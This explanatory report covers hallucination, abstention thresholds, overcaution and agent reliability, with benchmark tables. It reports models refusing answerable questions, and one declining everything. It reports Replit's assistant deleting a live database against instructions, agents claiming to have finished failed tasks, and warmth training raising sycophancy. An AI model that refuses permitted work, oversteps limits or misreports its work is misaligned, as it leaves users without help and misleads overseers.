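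The generator has to guess because the rules require an output at every step. If it could abstain, it could avoid errors by declining prompts that start with *b* until it had seen an example of one. But abstaining does not restore breadth. In the collection with multiples of 100, a generator that outputs only numbers it is sure of will never be wrong, but if K is N, the adversary can, for as long as it likes, limit the generator to about 1% of the valid numbers.

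## How much coverage is lost when a system declines to answer

A system that declines to answer when it is unsure, an approach researchers call selective prediction, makes fewer errors but also withholds some answers that would have been right. The number of right answers lost depends on how confident the system must be before it answers and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

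### When to answer

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If a system has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). Abstaining scores 0, so the system should answer only if

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. A system with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, so it should decline. With an 80% chance, it would score 0.2, so it should answer.

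The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that look up documents before answering, uses a penalty of 4, so a product should answer only if it is at least 80% sure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) goes up to a penalty of 100, which requires 99% confidence.

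Kalai and colleagues trace the use of error penalties to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on automatic recognition systems. Under Chow's rule, a system answers when its probability of being right is above a fixed threshold and otherwise declines. No other way of choosing questions gives fewer expected errors at the same coverage. If a system declined a question it had an 80% chance of getting right and answered one where its chance was 60%, swapping the two would leave coverage unchanged and reduce the expected number of errors by 0.2.

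Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage. Suppose a calibrated system is asked 1,000 questions and is 96% confident on 500 of them, 80% confident on 300 and 40% confident on 200.

| Questions it answers | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error among answers | Score with penalty 3 | Score with penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those at 96% | 50% | 480 | 20 | 4% | 420 | 300 |
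| Those at 96% and 80% | 80% | 720 | 80 | 10% | 480 | 0 |
| All | 100% | 800 | 200 | 20% | 200 | −1,000 |

The coverage and error columns give three points on the system's risk–coverage curve. To cut its error rate from 20% to 4%, the system has to decline half the questions, giving up 320 right answers to avoid 180 wrong ones.

If the system were instead 80% confident in every answer, its curve would be flat. If it declined half the questions, it would lose about 400 right answers and its error rate would stay at 20%. With a penalty of 9, its best option would be to decline everything.

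### Why accuracy scores encourage guessing

A test that reports only accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero, and a system raises its expected score by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that the same holds for any test that marks each answer right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that the way tests score "I don't know" matters because developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and models. The paper reports that, of ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam, another of the benchmarks, also reports calibration, but a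 model that was wrong every time would have perfect calibration if it stated 0% confidence in each answer.

The review shows that an incentive to guess exists, but it doesn't measure how much of models' guessing it causes. Developers can also accept a lower score. Kalai and colleagues ran their own comparison of OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA and got somewhat different figures from OpenAI's. They then repeated the test and added an instruction that only right answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

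| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no scoring rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy.

The change in GPT-5-mini's results also gives a rough estimate of how many right answers it lost by declining to answer. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 points. About one in eleven of the answers it had withheld would have been right. So a model can lose a lot of coverage but few right answers if it mostly declines the questions it would get wrong.

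### An experiment with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests use open rubrics, which state how errors and abstentions are scored. In February 2026 they tried them on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucination.

The method was a simple consistency check. A model answers the same question twice, independently, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The table gives the results before and after adding the check, with no scoring rule stated. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from published scores rounded to two decimal places, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

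| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 45% → 37% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Gemini 3 Pro lost the most right answers per error avoided, 10 for every 19. Even for Gemini, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. But many errors remained, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice.

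Next, the researchers added a scoring rule to each question, described as credit for abstaining, which has the same effect as a penalty for errors. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, the same threshold as with a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer. They tested credits equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. With one exception, the models declined more questions each time the credit rose.

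With a penalty of 1, stating the rule was enough to raise every model's average score per question. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the consistency check raised these two scores further, to 0.30 and 0.26.

The check also improved accuracy by one or two points when the penalty was zero. But for that condition, the researchers changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The gain came from choosing between answers, since abstaining cannot raise accuracy.

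With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right with a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% with a penalty of 9. The models answered too often even though the instructions had told them how sure to be. The check improved these scores as well, but it required generating two answers and a comparison for every question.

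Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that follows a stated rule well may still guess too much in ordinary conversation. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* avoids this problem by applying its penalty of 4 after the products respond, without disclosing it to them beforehand, so it measures how often the products abstain as sold.

### Results for newer models

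More recent figures come from a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for each wrong answer is 1. When the test came out in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

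A revised version, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 86 models scored almost the same on the published questions as on the unpublished ones, which suggests that they had not simply memorised the published ones.

The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. GPT-5.5's rate was 86%, but it got 57% of all questions right, so its overall error rate was 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37%. The website Live in the Future misread the 86% when it called the model "wrong, confidently, nearly nine times out of ten" on matters beyond its training data, because the rate leaves out any unfamiliar questions that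 the model worked out or guessed correctly.

The table converts the figures for three models that led the test on accuracy at different times in 2026.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 43 | 72.6% |
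| Claude Fable 5.2 | Revised | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and the highest net score on the revised test. It was wrong on about half as many questions as Fable 5.1, even though the questions were harder, and it left about the same share without a full answer. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Fable 5.2 would score 43 per 100 questions and Fable 5.1 about −4. With a penalty of 9 points, Fable 5.2 would score −29, which is lower than the 0 a system would get by declining every question.

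Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon are much more cautious than Fable 5.2. They have the lowest hallucination rates on the revised test, both 4%, so each was wrong on at most about 4% of all questions. Neither is among the top three on net score, where third place is 64. With a score no higher than that and so few wrong answers, each got at most about two thirds of the questions right and left roughly a third or more without a full answer. Fable 5.2 left only 9% without a full answer, but it was wrong on 12%.

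A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on the revised test, at 8%. Artificial Analysis at one point listed another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate on the original test, at 1%.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. If it then learns the answer to one of those 9, it makes no new errors, but its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* counts accuracy for 10% of the company's overall index and 100% minus the hallucination rate for 5%. This discourages guessing more than accuracy alone would, but the model's combined contribution from the two measures would fall from 10.04 points to 10.00 after it learned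 the extra answer.

Changes between models can reflect both knowledge and caution. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the test than its predecessor, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. In a less favourable case, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As shares of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 percentage points, so the two models' net scores were equal. A user for whom a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good would have been better off with Fable 5.

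### Training models to decline

Developers can also reward abstaining during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point, and "I don't know" earned *r* points, a value the researchers varied. Under this scheme, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2.

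Two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, were trained on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each cell for a model gives the percentages of questions it answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer.

| Reward for declining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
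| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Each question had four possible answers, so a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. When the reward for declining was −0.5, declining was therefore never better than guessing, and neither model declined any questions.

Before training, and with no option to decline, Qwen got 67.5% of questions right and 32.5% wrong. When it was trained with a reward of 0.3, its right answers fell by 19.5 points and its wrong answers by 22.2 points. Its coverage was then 58%, and about 18% of the answers it gave were wrong. Nearly half of the answers it withheld would have been right, compared with about one in eleven for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. Part of the difference is because Qwen's questions were multiple-choice, which makes them much easier to guess.

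Granite declined every question when the reward for declining was 0.3 points. Answering everything would have earned about −0.06 points per question, because Granite got 46.8% right and 53.2% wrong before training. A model that could tell which questions it was likely to get right might have scored higher by answering those and declining the rest.

On competition mathematics, where Granite had to write its own answers, the same training produced no abstentions. Granite almost never said "I don't know" before the training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. The researchers therefore first trained the model on questions where they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 39%.

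Jha and colleagues count this as a success, because the untrained model had been wrong on 54% of the questions. But reinforcement learning alone, without the preliminary step, produced a model that answered every question and got 34% wrong. The model that had learned to abstain answered fewer questions and got 43% of those wrong.

The researchers also tried a preliminary step that replaced only the answers to questions the model had got wrong. This did even worse on mathematics, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. They suggest that the model could not recover because abstentions made up too many of its examples, about 60%. The test sets had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be chance, and results from such small models may not hold for larger ones.

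### The cost of too much caution

OpenAI is right that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but Granite did so by learning to decline everything, which left it with no coverage.

Milder overcaution is harder to notice. In a test with 50 questions, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that telling two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to abstain when evidence was lacking stopped them from answering questions they should have declined. But both models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. A test made up only of unanswerable questions would have missed these unnecessary refusals.

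The threshold *L*/(1 + *L*) also assumes that declining does no harm. If abstaining carries a penalty of *c* points, a system should answer when its chance of being right is above (*L* − *c*)/(1 + *L*). When the penalty for errors is 3, a penalty of 1 for abstaining lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. Someone who must decide within minutes and has nobody else to ask may be better off with an answer that is 60% likely to be right than with none.

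A system can sometimes avoid choosing between answering and declining by giving a doubtful answer and stating its confidence. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that scoring only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions leaves out replies such as "I would guess". However, they think withholding an answer may often be better than giving it with a low-confidence warning, particularly for users who ignore such warnings.

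## Whether larger and more broadly trained models make fewer errors

A new model may answer more questions than its predecessor because it knows more or because it declines less. Between 2020 and 2023, models came to know more and also declined less. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) argued in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that users were worse off in one important respect, because they could no longer tell where a model would fail.

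### Early models that stopped declining

Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration. Model size is usually measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The smallest model had 350 million, and the largest of known size had about 176 billion. The models added numbers, unscrambled words, named the largest city within a given distance of another city, answered science questions and rearranged information such as schedules. The researchers worded each task in 15 different ways and classed the replies as correct, incorrect or avoidant. They also asked people how hard the questions looked, to compare the models' errors with what users would expect.

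Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, gave more correct answers. But they also avoided answering far less often, and GPT-4 almost never did. Wrong answers replaced much of this avoidance. The models did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones. Except for GPT-4 on the easier science questions, no model had a range of easy questions on which users could count on a correct answer. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the lowest level of difficulty. Someone who has watched a model add two 50-digit numbers will probably trust it to add 3,913 and 92, but given these results, that trust could be misplaced.

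Nine of the LLaMA and BLOOM models came in two versions with identical pretraining, one with instruction training and one without. The instructed versions avoided answering much less often and gave more wrong answers, so size alone does not explain the change. But wrong answers also became more common with size among the versions without instruction training.

The older models were less cautious than the word "avoidant" suggests. The category includes any text that fails to answer the question, and models without instruction training often produced such text. Some of the drop in avoidance was therefore a drop in rambling, which was no loss to users. When the instruction-trained models did avoid a question, they were more likely to say that they did not know the answer.

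The study left out models that use tools or reason at length, although such models now dominate. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar failures from later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples were hand-picked, so they show that the failures still happened but not how often. Some models have since become more willing to decline questions again, such as GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. Claude Fable 5.2 made fewer factual errors than its predecessor without leaving more questions unanswered. The lack of a range of easy tasks that models reliably get right has lasted longer. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still called capabilities "jagged", because leading systems could answer expert-level science questions yet struggled to count the objects in a picture.

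### Errors that build up in long answers

"Bigger language models are less reliable" is the opening sentence of Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a study of long factual answers. It covers six models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and five from the Llama and OLMo families. A Claude model split each answer into individual factual claims and checked them, in most of the tests by searching the web. Chakrabarti then estimated two quantities:

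- The initial gap is the share of claims that are unsupported at the start of an answer.
- Degradation is the relative rise in that share by the end of the answer, or (end − start)/start.

When the Qwen3 models wrote biographies, the initial gap was 97.0% for the smallest model and 13.8% for the largest, a sevenfold improvement. Degradation was 5.8% for the 1.7-billion model and 229.6% for the 32-billion model, or 39 times as much. (The smallest model's degradation was too close to zero to count.)

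The second comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that starts with 90% of its claims unsupported can get at most 11% worse before reaching 100%, while a model that starts at 14% can get several times worse. An appendix to the paper fits a straight line to the biography results, which makes the sizes of the changes easier to see. The column for the end of the answer is the sum of the two columns before it.

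| Qwen3 model (billions of parameters) | Unsupported at start | Rise by end (points) | Unsupported at end | Relative rise | Unsupported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90.4% | 2.7 | 93.1% | 3% | 91.3% |
| 1.7 | 82.5% | 7.1 | 89.6% | 9% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 56.6% | 24.3 | 80.9% | 43% | 71.9% |
| 8 | 40.6% | 17.7 | 58.3% | 44% | 52.5% |
| 14 | 21.7% | 15.2 | 36.9% | 70% | 32.8% |
| 32 | 20.3% | 22.3 | 42.6% | 110% | 34.9% |

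From 4 to 32 billion parameters, the relative rise in the error rate from the start to the end of an answer more than doubled, but the rise in percentage points got slightly smaller. The largest model was also wrong far less often at the end of an answer than the three smallest were at the start. Total error generally fell with size, but the 32-billion model did slightly worse than the 14-billion one on biographies and on a set of topics from real chatbot conversations. In the Llama and OLMo families, every step up in size reduced total error on all three sets of prompts. If "reliable" means rarely wrong, the larger models were generally more reliable.

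Chakrabarti's evidence that errors lead to further errors is more persuasive. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the 8-billion-parameter model's next claim was unsupported 50% of the time after an unsupported claim and 29% of the time after a supported one. For the smallest model, the figures were 80% and 74%. In another experiment, a larger model ran alongside the one writing the answer. Where the two diverged strongly, the procedure held back words on which their disagreement was unusually large or small. This removed 35–74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. Few users could run a second, larger model, and Chakrabarti treats the result as an upper limit on what such a correction could do. All the models ran with their reasoning mode off, so the figures may not apply to leading chatbots. Still, a reader who has time to check only part of a long answer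 might do well to start near the end.

### Names of things that do not exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) found a clearer case of larger models doing worse. Their benchmark has 62,411 invented names, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Delta Air train crash", which a program assembled from parts of real names. They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of more than three billion documents. A model should decline to describe something that does not exist, so they counted any other reply as a hallucination.

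The questions covered whether each thing existed, what it was, when it dated from, and where it was found or took place. The table averages the published rates over these four kinds of question and two samples, one of technical terms and one of names of events, works and places.

| Model | Parameters | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 1.7 billion | 21.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | 13.2% |
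| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | 8.9% |
| Qwen 3 | 14 billion | 7.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 32 billion | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 21.7% |

Qwen 3's 32-billion-parameter model failed to abstain 8% of the time when asked directly whether an invented event, work or place existed, and 43% of the time when asked where it was or had happened. The model could often recognise an invented name, but was much less likely to abstain when the question presupposed that the thing existed.

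These results do not isolate the effect of size. The two Llama models come from different releases, so their training may differ too. A model could also get a perfect score by declining every question. Jung and Gonen checked for this in some of the models and found that those with the lowest hallucination rates, including the smaller Llama, tended to decline more questions about real, common things. They did not check the largest Qwen and Llama models, which may be worse at spotting invented names or just more willing to answer questions of any kind.

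A test of programming requests isolates the effect of size better. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) includes two OpenAI gpt-oss models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The larger model hallucinated in 26% of cases when asked for code that is theoretically impossible, and the smaller one in 30%. When the request named a plausible software component that nobody had published, the rates were 80% and 79%. Across all the models tested, size helped much more with theoretical impossibilities than with invented components. A model can learn why a task is impossible, but the choice of which package names to register is arbitrary. A chatbot with web search can look up the name, and Jung and Gonen observed that searching often helped commercial chatbots abstain.

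### Generalists and specialists

If breadth makes a model less reliable, a specialised model should make fewer errors in its own field. Jung and Gonen tested this on three specialised models and the general models they were built from, using questions with invented medical and legal terms. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, hallucinated on 47% of questions, compared with 90% for the general version. But BioMistral, a biomedical version of Mistral, hallucinated more often than the original (76% compared with 67%), and SaulLM, a legal model also based on Mistral, did so much more often (90% compared with 64%). Extra training in a field may make a model more fluent in its vocabulary without making it better at recognising unfamiliar terms.

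Comparisons on real medical material are just as mixed. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of text from clinical practice, found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts. It attributes this partly to outdated base models and to training data drawn mostly from research literature instead of patient records. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, a medical model, beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, on medical questions. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) compared models that also interpret medical images. It reports that specialist models often did better on the types of image they had trained on, but generalised poorly to rarer types.

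The most realistic comparison, though also the hardest to interpret, is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). In it, 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. The questions came from doctors using OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate.

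OpenEvidence had an advantage because the questions came from its own users and the company prepared and sent out the surveys. On questions from HealthBench, an outside benchmark, its lead in accuracy shrank to 14.1 points. GPT-5.5 also usually gave the shorter answer, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Preferences don't measure error rates, since both answers in a pair may be right or both wrong. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering for a particular group of users, and do not conclude that general models are unsuited to the work. They also acknowledge that an earlier study reached a different result. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a study that put general models ahead of specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks, along with a reply that the benchmarks were too limited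 to support firm conclusions.

### When a friendlier model makes more mistakes

Developers also broaden a model's training by adding aims, such as a pleasant manner. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026, first released in 2025), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured the drawbacks of one such aim, warmth. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone without changing the content, then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies.

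On questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief.

The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so the extra training alone did not cause the errors. The warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed most of the problem.

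But the result does not show that warmth and accuracy must conflict. Training on the rewritten replies rewarded a friendly tone, and the replies included no examples written specifically to show friendly disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on such examples, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but tested neither.

### Predicting failure from the demands of a task

Users can work around predictable errors. The 2024 study rated each question on a single scale of difficulty for people, and found that models succeeded less often as difficulty rose but were not dependable even on easy questions. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same first author, Lexin Zhou, replaces that scale with 18. They rate what a question demands in areas such as logical reasoning, attention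 and knowledge of the natural sciences, and most ratings run from 0 to 5 or higher. GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five people on a sample.

The ratings help explain results that look contradictory. One 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, scored 90.5% on one mathematics benchmark and 13.3% on another. A typical question on the first requires level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, while questions on the second require around level 4 and sometimes 5. The model's measured abilities in these two areas are 4.5 and 4.3, which means it has about an even chance of answering questions at those levels correctly.

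The researchers then trained a simple program to predict, from the ratings alone, whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. Its score was how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong, so guessing would score 50%. Averaged over 15 models, the program scored 84% on familiar kinds of question, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. Its probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing by an average of about 4 percentage points on the new benchmarks.

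A system could use such predictions to decline questions it is likely to get wrong before trying to answer them. On an unfamiliar benchmark, however, the program still puts a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order, so the system would answer some questions wrongly and decline others it would have got right. The program cannot identify a set of questions on which the system never makes errors. The 15 models also predate the current generation, and the researchers acknowledge that they had few good questions at the highest levels of demand.

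### Separating size, breadth and training method

In the three model families covered by the same study, knowledge scores depended mostly on size, while reasoning scores rose in models trained to work through problems step by step. A larger model may therefore be no better at reasoning than a smaller one.

Model size and breadth of training usually change together. A new model tends to have more parameters than the last, more training text on more subjects, and a different method of post-training. If its error rate changes, nobody outside the company can tell which of these was responsible. Among the comparisons above, the paired models that Zhou and colleagues used isolate the effect of instruction training, and the two gpt-oss models come close to isolating the effect of size, but none isolates the effect of breadth. The specialist models MedGemma, BioMistral and SaulLM are also poor evidence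 about breadth, because they are general models with extra training in one field and keep much of their earlier breadth.

A direct test would require developers to train models from scratch. They could use three model sizes and three ranges of subjects: medicine alone, medicine with law and programming, and all subjects. Each combination would get two kinds of post-training, one that penalises wrong answers and one that only rewards right ones, for a total of 18 models. All of them would be trained on the same medical texts the same number of times, then tested on the same medical questions, including some with no answer. The fair comparison would be between their error rates when they answer the same share of the questions.

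In this grid, the broader models would also get more training in total. A second grid could keep total training fixed, so that medicine's share shrinks as other subjects are added. If medical errors rose with breadth in both grids, and at every model size, breadth itself would be making the models less reliable. If errors rose only in the second grid, the likelier cause would be too little training on medicine, which more total training could fix.

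## How consistently AI agents succeed at the same task

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web, editing files or issuing refunds. Developers usually report the share of tasks an agent completes when it tries each one once, which doesn't show whether it would complete the same tasks if it tried them again.

Two agents can each complete 90% of their tasks but differ in consistency. One passes the same nine tasks in ten every time and always fails the tenth, so users can find out which tasks to keep away from it. The other has a 90% chance of passing any task on any attempt, which means users have to check all its work.

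### How errors compound

An erratic agent with a 90% chance of passing each attempt at a task has a 0.9^8, or about 43%, chance of passing it eight times in a row. A steady agent with the same average pass rate passes 90% of tasks eight times in a row.

The arithmetic that limits how reliable a long output can be also applies to the steps of a long task. If a task has 100 steps and a single wrong step ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete 99% of such tasks, it would have to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

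Both calculations assume independence, meaning that the outcome of one attempt or step doesn't change the odds for the others. Real agents are consistent on some tasks and erratic on others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page where the research nonprofit METR publishes its tests of AI agents, gives an example. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed tasks half the time, its average success rate would be 50%. With independent attempts, that rate would give it a 0.4% chance of passing a task eight times in a row. But because it always passes some tasks, it would do so on about a third of them.

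Repeated failures also tend to resemble each other. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (De la Gueronniere, 2026) describes tests by the company Toloka of 18 models on about 1,000 office tasks in fields such as logistics and banking. Most models attempted each task five times. In about 74% of cases where a GPT or Claude model had mixed results on a task and failed it more than once, all the failed runs contained the same error. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to record a refund to a guest whose rental had fewer bedrooms than advertised. It paid the same amount in all five runs, but recorded it correctly as a full refund in three and wrongly as a partial refund in two.

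De la Gueronniere concludes that retries and majority votes do not fix errors of this kind, but a majority vote would have fixed this one, since three of the five runs were right. Voting makes matters worse when the wrong answer is more common, because extra runs make that answer more likely to win.

Steps within a task aren't independent either. One error makes another more likely, as Chakrabarti found with factual claims. If an agent's errors are concentrated in a few runs, more than 37% of its runs will contain no errors.

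An agent can also detect and fix its mistakes. If it fixes nine in ten before they do damage, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting mistake, and it completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time. But it has to detect them first, and in Toloka's tests, models other than OpenAI's reported that they had finished the job in 28% to 45% of their failed runs. Some mistakes also can't be fixed. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

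### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University divide reliability into four dimensions, drawing on engineering practice in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry. They measure these dimensions with 12 metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, averaged over tasks |
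| | Types of action | Similarity between runs in the mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools sometimes fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, divided by normal accuracy |
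| | Wording | Accuracy on reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure, over all such pairs |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
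| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, on tasks that have any |

Each agent attempted every task five times. A task scores 1 for outcome consistency if the agent passed all five attempts or failed all five, 0.36 if four of the five had the same result, and 0.04 if only three did. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

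The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated airline customers who want to book, change or cancel flights. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26. An earlier version of the study covered 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, according to a submission on agent security from Princeton University. The final version covers 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

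Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives scores for all 15 agents. These five show the range.

| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Mid-range | 49.9% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Mid-range | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
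| Highest overall reliability | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
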